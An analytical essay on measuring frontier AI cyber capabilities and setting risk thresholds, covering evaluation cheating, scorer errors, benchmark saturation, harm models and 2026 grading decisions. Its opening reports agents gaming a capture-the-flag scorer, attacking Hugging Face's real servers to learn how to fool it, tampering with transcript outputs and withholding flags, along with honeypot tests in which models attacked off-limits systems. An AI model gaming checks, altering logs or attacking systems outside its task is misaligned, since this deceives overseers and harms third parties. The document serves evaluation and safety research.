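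The agents had found a way to produce the flags without completing their tasks. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they put most of their joint effort into learning how the scoring worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's scorer for this run didn't check transcripts, so it would have passed any agent that submitted a correct flag, however the agent got it. A recorded success in such a run may show only that the agent had the flag.

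A recorded failure is also hard to interpret. The task may have been impossible, or the agent may have withheld a flag it already had. Some agents ruined their own runs with experiments meant to help other agents. An agent that fails could still be highly skilled, since agents that hadn't solved their assigned tasks helped break into a real company's servers. Because the agents shared discoveries, their runs weren't independent, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply.

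Impossible tasks made cheating worse. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 22% of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. A broken task can therefore lower a score directly, but it can also raise the score by leading agents to cheat.

Even the transcripts may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found altered command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the alterations were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differed from the transcripts that the investigators received. Evaluators should keep a separate record that the model cannot access.

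### How common shortcuts are

All five models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some cyber tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often.

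A cheating attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and with an AI monitor, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. Asking the model is a poor substitute for this review, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates genuine solutions from shortcuts by examining the steps in each run. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, six models captured the flag in a median of 36% of runs, with 62% of those flags obtained genuinely. That suggests a genuine success rate of about 22%.

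Testers can also build the check into the task. *ExploitGym* requires both a flag and an AI judge's confirmation that the model used the intended vulnerability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added a honeypot test. It simulates the benchmark's surroundings and records whether a model attacks them instead of its assigned target. Astra never attacked the surroundings, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half the tests.

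Removing internet access prevents many shortcuts, but it may also remove information that a real attacker would have. OpenAI used an offline version of ExploitGym for Astra's launch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% on it with no time limit, compared with 35% reported elsewhere with a six-hour limit. Fewer shortcuts could explain the lower score, but so could the different set of tasks or a different token limit.

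### Errors in scorers and targets

A scorer can misgrade attempts even when the model doesn't cheat. For SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grader could not accurately identify which part of the code had caused a crash, so it added an AI agent that audits each attempt. AI judges also make mistakes, so testers should have experts grade a sample of attempts and use those grades to estimate the error rates a and b.

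*ExploitBench* runs each exploit several times with a different memory layout, so an exploit that depends on one fixed layout fails. This check takes little effort and requires no human judgement.

Targets can also be easier than testers intended, as the unplanned foothold in Zero Energy shows. In one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the public product's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without the second run, the result would have overstated what the model had achieved.

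Irregular's tests included a browser with its sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page, switched off. Astra ran its own code inside the browser process, but Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have had to escape the sandbox.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on CVE-Bench, which has 40 tasks. Two models with true success rates of 95% and 99% would differ by fewer than two tasks on average, and any remaining failures might come from broken tasks. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench and its internal CTFs because of saturation.

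Slater's assessment of public benchmarks, which Axios published in July 2026, fits the older tests but is too broad for the newer ones. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, well above the 30.4% that OpenAI listed for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score.

Evaluators are replacing the old puzzles with attacks on realistic or real systems, as in FrontierCyber. OpenAI's new internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on software similar to OpenAI's own. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1.

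New benchmarks can saturate quickly too. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how programs function without their source code, and it uses 19 private programs to avoid contamination. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so the benchmark was nearly saturated when OpenAI adopted it.

The US government planned a classified benchmarking process, with a deadline of August 1, 2026. Keeping the tests secret slows contamination, but it prevents outsiders from checking for the other errors described in this section.

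### What a published result should disclose

*CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, points out that a best-of-several score can't be compared with a single-attempt score. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) criticises developers for reporting cyber scores without checking for cheating. For example, Anthropic excluded cheated trials from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its cyber tests.

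For an outsider to audit a success rate, the developer should publish:

- the exact model version, which safeguards were off, and how often the model refused
- the harness, its tools and internet access, and every limit on tokens, turns and time
- whether the model learned that an answer was wrong and could submit another
- the number of trials and successes for each task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts
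- the model's training cutoff, and when each task or its solution became public
- how many tasks have a confirmed solution
- how often the scorer disagreed with experts on a sample of runs
- how many transcripts somebody reviewed, with separate rates for all passes and genuine passes
- any difference between the target and the product that people actually use
- what the testers did to raise the score, and the safety margin they applied

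Without such details, readers can't resolve even simple discrepancies. On September 1, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted off-limits systems in 56% of its honeypot tests. The Astra launch page gave 48% and didn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the test, the model version or the number of trials.

Full disclosure would have drawbacks, because published tasks end up in training data and working exploits help attackers. CSIS recommends that developers reveal enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, but not instructions that would enable misuse. A developer could publish the settings and counts, and show the tasks and transcripts only to an independent auditor.

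The Hugging Face investigation shows that this is possible but difficult. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

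## How the place of a threshold is justified

Even with an accurate success rate, a developer still has to decide how high a rate is too high. If a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended corporate network, in 20% of trials, someone has to explain why safeguards should start at 20% rather than 2% or 80%. Some researchers derive the threshold from the amount of harm society will tolerate. Others set it where models begin to do something new, or far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare.

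### Working back from tolerable harm

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

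A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold in three steps. It decides how much risk is tolerable, builds a risk model that traces the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and finds the ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. For cyberattacks, the basic formula is

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm per success. If an attack has k stages,

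P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where each p is the probability of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If society would tolerate another $50 million a year, and AI affects only the success rate, safeguards have to start before that rate reaches 15%.

Koessler and colleagues argue that this method has two advantages. It puts different dangers in the same unit, so a company can make its cyber and biological thresholds equally strict. It also settles what is tolerable before the results come in, when the company has less reason to rationalize accepting them. The objections are that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and that a company with a limit to stay under has an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues accept both objections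 and recommend that risk estimates inform where a capability threshold is set, but not determine it. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide what is tolerable.

Two American laws already provide figures for harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California's law, the harm must come from a single incident.

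The statute gives a severity but no numerical likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both. Tolerating a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion incident means accepting $10 million of expected harm per year, while tolerating one such incident every year means accepting $1 billion. A developer could therefore derive very different capability thresholds from the same statute, depending on the likelihood it tolerates.

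### A worked example

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It starts from the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total is made up of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses, and $100 billion in extra defence costs. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 earlier estimates and built their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for security spending.

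The July model divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimates how many more attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed. The table combines the last two kinds.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords, account takeover | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
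| Business email fraud | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft from large firms | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Attacks through suppliers | $35bn | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30bn | 2% | 0.1% to 0.2% | $0.01bn |
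| Total | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

For phishing, the model assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. A 20% increase adds 16 million attempts. If 12% of those succeed, at $10,000 each, the total is $19.2 billion. The 60% figure for large firms comes from Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

The total of $67.9 billion in added harm assumes that anyone can use the model through a public service. To bring it below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. Publishing the weights would double the added harm to $135.8 billion. Adding ordinary safety filters to the public service would reduce the total to $39.3 billion, and restricting the service to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

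The reassuring figure for vetted customers depends on guesses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that vetting leaves attackers of large firms with 0.9% of the exposure they would have under public access. If the true share were 5%, the total would pass $1 billion. The paper acknowledges the uncertainty and calls the access figures targets for an audit.

The other inputs are also the researchers' choices. They picked the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the split between kinds of attack is an assumption. They also have two estimates of how often AI succeeds against large firms, 60% from the range and 8.4% from the stage-by-stage calculation mentioned earlier.

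The model omits AI's benefits to defenders, who can use the same AI to filter phishing emails and find flaws to patch. If defenders' AI prevented half the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, or to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of that harm.

On the other hand, the model may underestimate the harm, because it applies the better success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals in the first six rows reached the same rates, they would add roughly $97 billion. None of these corrections brings the estimated harm from public access below $1 billion a year, so that conclusion is fairly robust.

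The $1 billion limit has a much weaker justification. The paper compares an annual total of $67.9 billion with California's figure for a single incident, though it says it uses that figure only as an order-of-magnitude reference. The total comes mostly from small crimes, so it doesn't imply 68 billion-dollar incidents a year. In the two kinds of attack where an average success costs more than $1 billion, the model predicts an extra success about once in 380 years. Attacks through suppliers average $500 million per success and would add a success about every three years, and some of those might reach the statutory figure.

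An annual limit of $1 billion in damage is too strict for common cybercrime and too lax for disasters. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that it corresponds to a 0.2% increase in cybercrime, so almost any tool that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed it. Yet it would allow a $1 billion disaster every year. It would make more sense to cap the percentage increase in common crime and, separately, the probability of a disaster.

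Nobody could check a 0.2% increase afterwards either. Lukosiute and colleagues find the data too incomplete to detect small increases caused by AI. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

### Why the total can't place a rung for hardened targets

Common crime, in the first four rows of the table, accounts for 73% of the added harm. The skills it requires, such as writing a convincing email, have little to do with breaking into a hardened network, so a threshold based on total added harm would mostly measure the wrong skills.

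The harm model predicts $49.9 billion of added harm even with no completions of The Last Ones, because its estimate for common crimes doesn't depend on results from that range. With 2 completions in 10, the total rises to $55.9 billion. A developer who worked back from a limit of $1 billion would find that every AI model in the comparison was already far over it, including those that never finished the range.

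Working back to a threshold for one kind of attack at a time is more informative. For attacks on large firms, the model's added harm is $30 billion multiplied by the completion rate, so $1 billion of added harm corresponds to a completion rate of 3.3%. That is a usable threshold, though testers would need 89 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model was below it. Uncertainty in the $500 billion baseline alone could put the threshold between 1.7% and 17%.

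For zero-day attacks on hardened organisations, which are closest to OpenAI's Critical level, $1 billion corresponds to a 16% success rate if AI adds 5% more attempts. If AI doubled the number of attempts, that rate would fall to 0.8%. The volume of attacks therefore matters at least as much as the success rate, and no cyber range measures volume. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that autonomous attackers could make its volume figures far too low. Its 1% success rate for these attacks also looks out of date after the two Astra models' results on Zero Energy, even though that range effectively let the models start inside the target.

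*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that companies focus too much on novel threats, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched network, and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. If most of the harm comes from phishing, perhaps companies should worry less about hardened targets and more about phishing. This is a good argument for a separate phishing threshold with its own tests, but it doesn't help decide where to set the threshold for intrusion. Adding the two kinds of harm together makes both harder to see.

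The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a risk may involve several related scenarios that interact, and warns against settling too early on simplified scores in risk estimates generally.

### SaferAI's nine models

The July paper took its method from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts it among the field's few foundational publications. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

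Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

Two benchmarks were used, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges were ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes.

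An expert might be told, for example, that an AI model can solve a particular BountyBench task and everything easier. The expert then estimates how often a ransomware gang with that AI model would get into a small company's network, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. One model of ransomware attacks has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so a full set is 50 estimates per expert, or fewer if the researchers skipped factors they considered nearly certain.

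Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop, and then revised them. To combine the answers, a program picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the harm. The program repeated this many times to produce a distribution of possible harm.

The experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

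In seven of the nine models, the AI available in 2025 increased expected harm, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. The increases came sometimes from more attackers, sometimes from higher success rates and sometimes from more damage, which suggests that a threshold based only on success rates would miss part of the effect.

The estimated harm fell in the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but the researchers also found a technical cause. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the small chance of very high values and lowered the average.

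Human and AI estimates could be compared only for ransomware attacks on small firms. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

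The human experts were not very consistent either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task. They disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. This is a problem for setting a threshold, because the threshold depends on the hardest tasks.

A developer could use such a model to place a threshold by plotting expected harm against the hardest task solved and finding where the curve crosses the tolerable level. With the humans' estimates, harm rose steadily with difficulty, so the curve would cross that level once. With Claude's estimates, harm sometimes fell as tasks got harder, so the curve could cross it several times, as with the uneven FrontierCyber results.

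Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them still helps because experts can see exactly which estimate they disagree about. I find this argument persuasive for the structure of the models, but less so for the figures that only Claude supplied.

The choice of benchmark also limits how long the results last. By July 2026, leading models scored about 93% on Cybench, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excluded it as saturated. No Cybench score can now trigger a higher estimate. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the largest increase in the study, for phishing, relies on an indirect measure of ability.

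### Harm from one difficult capability

A risk model can avoid the problem of common crime by tracing the consequences of a single difficult skill. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) does this for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. It considers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data.

Such a worm needs an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive rights and doesn't require a victim to click on anything. In April 2017, a group leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion. Once the exploits were available, the remaining work of building a worm evidently wasn't much of an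 obstacle.

Halstead and Righetti then define a capability precisely enough to test: with the AI model, 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents per round, and combined the answers with their own risk model. They estimate that if anyone could download such a model without safeguards, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

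This estimate is much more useful for a threshold than the $67.9 billion total, because nearly all the harm depends on the capability in question. The damage also comes in large single incidents, as in California's definition. If harm rose in proportion to the share of hackers who succeeded, $1 billion a year would correspond to between 2.5% and 25% of them succeeding.

But the estimate relies on a small survey, and its respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm. The survey also predates Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the capability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now say both dates look conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model at the level of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would already qualify.

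Disasters without a precedent are harder still. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks against the US power grid. A catastrophe there would leave about 100 million people without power for around a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of the worst grid cyberattack so far. The July model calculates new attempts as a percentage of old ones, so it gives zero for attacks that have never happened. Somebody has to estimate the number of those attempts from scratch.

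### Bayesian networks

Even with a good estimate of harm, the developer is still comparing one uncertain number with a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, objects to thresholds that classify a model as either safe or dangerous, and proposes Bayesian networks instead.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states. In the Berkeley team's phishing example, one node might be the quality of an AI-written attack, with "expert-level" as one of its states. The network can combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion, and new evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

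A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can reliably break into defended networks. A capable model would pass a certain test 80% of the time, and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is capable becomes

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

If the model fails the test, the probability that it is capable drops from 30% to 9%. Suppose that harm would exceed the tolerable level with a probability of 50% if the model is capable and 5% if it isn't. The chance of intolerable harm is then 18.5% before the test, 40% if the model passes and 9% if it fails. A developer that requires safeguards when this chance is above 10% would need them before testing and could lift them if the model failed.

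The advantage of a network is that a failed test counts as evidence without settling the matter, and evidence from outside the laboratory counts too. The Berkeley paper describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A network could use that report to revise the estimated probability of autonomous attacks, whereas a benchmark threshold takes only test results into account.

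But a network still uses a cut-off, which is 10% in the example, and the decision to apply safeguards is still yes or no. The network moves the cut-off from a test score to a probability of harm, which is a better place for it because that is what people care about. This also makes the cut-off harder for an outsider to check, since lowering the 30% starting estimate to 10% would reduce the pre-test chance of intolerable harm to 9.5%, just below the cut-off.

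SaferAI's models are already Bayesian networks, and their results depend heavily on who fills in the probability tables. The Berkeley researchers expect early networks to be small and to answer narrow questions. A network limited to intrusions into hospitals, for example, would at least give experts something specific to debate.

### A change in what models can do

The lowest level in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts at the first full completion of The Last Ones. This starting point doesn't depend on any of these estimates, because a developer can observe a first completion directly without guessing how many criminals there are. The paper says it would stand even if all the dollar figures were revised.

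A new ability isn't necessarily dangerous. Models do something for the first time every month, and most of these firsts don't call for safeguards. Anyone who places a threshold at a new ability therefore has to explain what harm it could cause.

In the paper's harm model, added harm to large firms rises linearly with the completion rate. Raising the rate from 0% to 1% adds $300 million in harm, the same as raising it from 50% to 51%, so the harm model doesn't justify placing the threshold at the first completion.

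A better explanation is that full completion removes the need for skilled labour. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours. At that rate, ten experts each working 2,000 hours a year could carry out 1,000 attacks a year. If a model can finish an attack alone, money and computing power limit the number of attempts instead, and that number could rise by far more than the 10% assumed in the July model.

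The change may be less abrupt than this suggests. If a model needed one hour of an expert's help per attack, the same ten people could carry out 20,000 attacks a year, even if the model had never completed the range by itself. Much of the danger from skilled criminals would therefore arrive before the first completion. The first completion is still the important moment for people who lack the expertise to provide that help.

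This is one reason to use such a threshold to trigger a closer investigation, including an estimate of harm. The rung also depends on the length of the range and can't distinguish between the strongest models. It works well as a trigger because it is easy to check and leaves a company little room to argue. Higher rungs would need their own visible changes. A good candidate would be the first time a model completes a network with current patches and active defenders, and testers could agree on the network before any model succeeds.

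### Thresholds that buy time

A threshold can also sit deliberately below the level of ability that would cause intolerable harm. Developers need time to build safeguards, and tests happen only every so often. If ability doubles every D months and the developer needs L months of warning, the threshold should be

Trigger level = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

Suppose the danger starts when a model can complete attacks that would take a human expert 40 hours. A developer needs six months to prepare safeguards and tests its models every three months, so it wants nine months of warning. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the developer should start preparing safeguards when the horizon reaches about 11 hours. Under AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it could wait until the horizon reaches 18 hours.

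This margin covers ability that later models will gain. A developer also needs a separate margin for ability the model already has, because attackers may get more out of it than the testers did.

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress is uneven. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have used up most of a nine-month buffer at once. The developer could use a longer buffer, or test during training to catch a jump before the model is finished.

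A deeper problem is that the calculation starts from a danger level that needs its own justification. If that level is badly chosen, a threshold set at half of it will be too. The reply is that a rough danger level is enough for an early trigger, because erring on the side of caution does less harm than discovering the danger too late.

Whether a threshold should be set low depends on whether the early safeguards have few downsides and are reversible. More frequent testing and tighter security for the model's weights meet that description fairly well. Refusing to help with security work doesn't, because it immediately takes a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

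Precautionary measures can also become permanent. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept that designation for newer models in April 2026. That was reasonable because the newer models were more capable. But a policy should specify what evidence would justify ending a precaution, because otherwise the developer has little reason to keep looking for that evidence.

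The buffer is valuable only if somebody uses it. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release, but several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. A developer could set the length of its buffer by measuring how long hospitals, utilities and small firms take to install an urgent patch.

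## Three grading decisions in 2026

OpenAI graded GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, and released both widely. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview no cyber grade but restricted it the most tightly of the three, letting only a small group of partners use it.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, before it released GPT-5.5. It says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. Only vetted users could use GPT-5.5 for advanced cyber work.

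The public results fit the definition of High only loosely. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two or three of ten attempts, and The Decoder reports that a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also took over the whole network in its best attempt. But that network is weakly defended, and the attack route to High requires "reasonably hardened targets". GPT-5.5's CyberGym score covers only already known flaws.

OpenAI often says it is "treating" a model as High, which lets it apply safeguards before it has proof. This took little extra effort with GPT-5.5 because the safeguards for High models were already in place.

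### What Anthropic did without a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April, attributes the limited release largely to the model's cyber abilities. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. According to a footnote, the decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

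The card also concludes that "catastrophic risks remain low", even though Anthropic considered the model too risky to release generally. That conclusion rests on a policy assessment that covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyber misuse. Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence, but the card's cyber chapter doesn't assign the model to one.

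That chapter reports a test on Firefox 147 in which Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of known crashes and ran five trials from each, 250 in total. The model was very reliable at picking exploitable flaws and building exploits for them, but almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. The 250 trials are therefore much weaker evidence that the model can exploit many different flaws than one would expect from their number. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still beat its predecessors, and it used four distinct flaws overall. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, so none of these successes was a complete browser compromise.

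External testers got mixed results too. The model completed a corporate network simulation that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three categories of possible misuse. The first includes building worms and is almost never benign, the second includes exploit development, and the third includes detecting vulnerabilities and is usually benign. Anthropic chose not to block the exchanges that the classifiers flagged, because the partners needed help with this kind of work. It relied on controlling who used the model, so it could leave the model fairly unrestricted. For a general release of a model with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block the first category and much of the second.

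A formal threshold probably wouldn't have made Anthropic any stricter in April, but it would have helped with later decisions. Without one, outsiders can't tell what evidence would end the restrictions or whether they should apply to the next model.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the model's ability

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests. *How good is Mythos?*, an early analysis, pooled the available evaluations and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the existing trend. Its main evidence against a large jump was the model's CyberGym score of 83.1%, barely above GPT-5.5's.

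In June, Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead at seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval for GPT-5.5's lead was 1 to 5 months. These intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case a much better model could gain only a point or two. Epoch AI gave more weight to newer tests with room for improvement, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

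Testers had also used two versions of the model. Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint that really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. AISI's April result on The Last Ones came from the weaker version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI's result for the stronger version appeared in May, about a month after the launch. A grade based on AISI's April figures would therefore have applied to a version that the partners weren't using.

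The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

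Epoch AI seems right that the advance in exploitation was real and the advance in discovery is uncertain. Mythos Preview might even have met OpenAI's Critical definition five months before Astra did, based on Anthropic's description of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The failure against a patched sandbox is evidence against that. The same conflict came up with Astra.

### Astra moves from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

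On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By September 1, after further testing, OpenAI believed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

OpenAI hasn't published what cyber result would have changed its conclusion in either direction. Its biology assessment of the same model is much easier to follow because OpenAI lists four tests for Critical ability, with a provisional cut-off for each. Astra met none of the cut-offs. In the cyber assessment, OpenAI gives no cut-offs and says only that the evidence as a whole led to its conclusion.

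The most important evidence came from tests on real software, supervised by OpenAI's security experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the task. The experts could step in for safety or to validate results, but they weren't allowed to offer technical ideas or steer the research.

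Astra found several zero-days in a widely used browser and built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full administrator rights on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's September 1 post says Astra combined multiple vulnerabilities in this second attack, but the system card, published two days later, says it used one.

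The table compares the published evidence with each part of the Critical definition, either route of which is enough.

| Part of the definition | Published evidence | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional zero-day exploits | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, and two zero-days used during a benchmark | Little |
| All severity levels | Commands run on the host, and full administrator rights | Whether each system needs the full range |
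| Many systems | One browser and one operating system | How many others the experts tried |
| Hardened | OpenAI describes both as hardened, and the final browser attack worked on the official release | The exact configurations |
| Real-world critical systems | Both products are widely deployed | Whether wide use makes software "critical" |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical help | They did ask Astra to adapt its browser attack |
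| Second route: novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | An average success rate of 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | Whether those targets were hardened |

In the browser run, the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack from a less protected copy to the official release. That request might disqualify the run under a literal reading of "without human intervention", but it seems a weak reason to reject the result, because it changed the target and gave the model no help with the attack.

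The evidence for the second route was limited in September. Irregular's scenarios test long attacks, but the system card doesn't describe the defences, and OpenAI reported no test of its own against a defended network. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the designation follows the first route, so OpenAI presumably relied on that one.

### Whether two products are "many"

One browser and one operating system are not many systems in any ordinary sense. The two zero-days from the benchmark don't add much breadth, because both came from a test of Chrome's V8 engine. If the browser in the expert-led test was also Chrome, they add no new product.

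Other tests covered more software. Astra succeeded at ten Sandbox Bench challenges: four of the five that targeted runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the fourteen that targeted file parsers, and one of the three that targeted network proxies. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on the security of these components, because further layers of protection contain them. Irregular's tests added databases and mobile phones, but Irregular doesn't describe any of the systems Astra broke into as fully hardened. The published successes therefore cover a wide range of software, but between them, OpenAI and Irregular call only two of the targets hardened.

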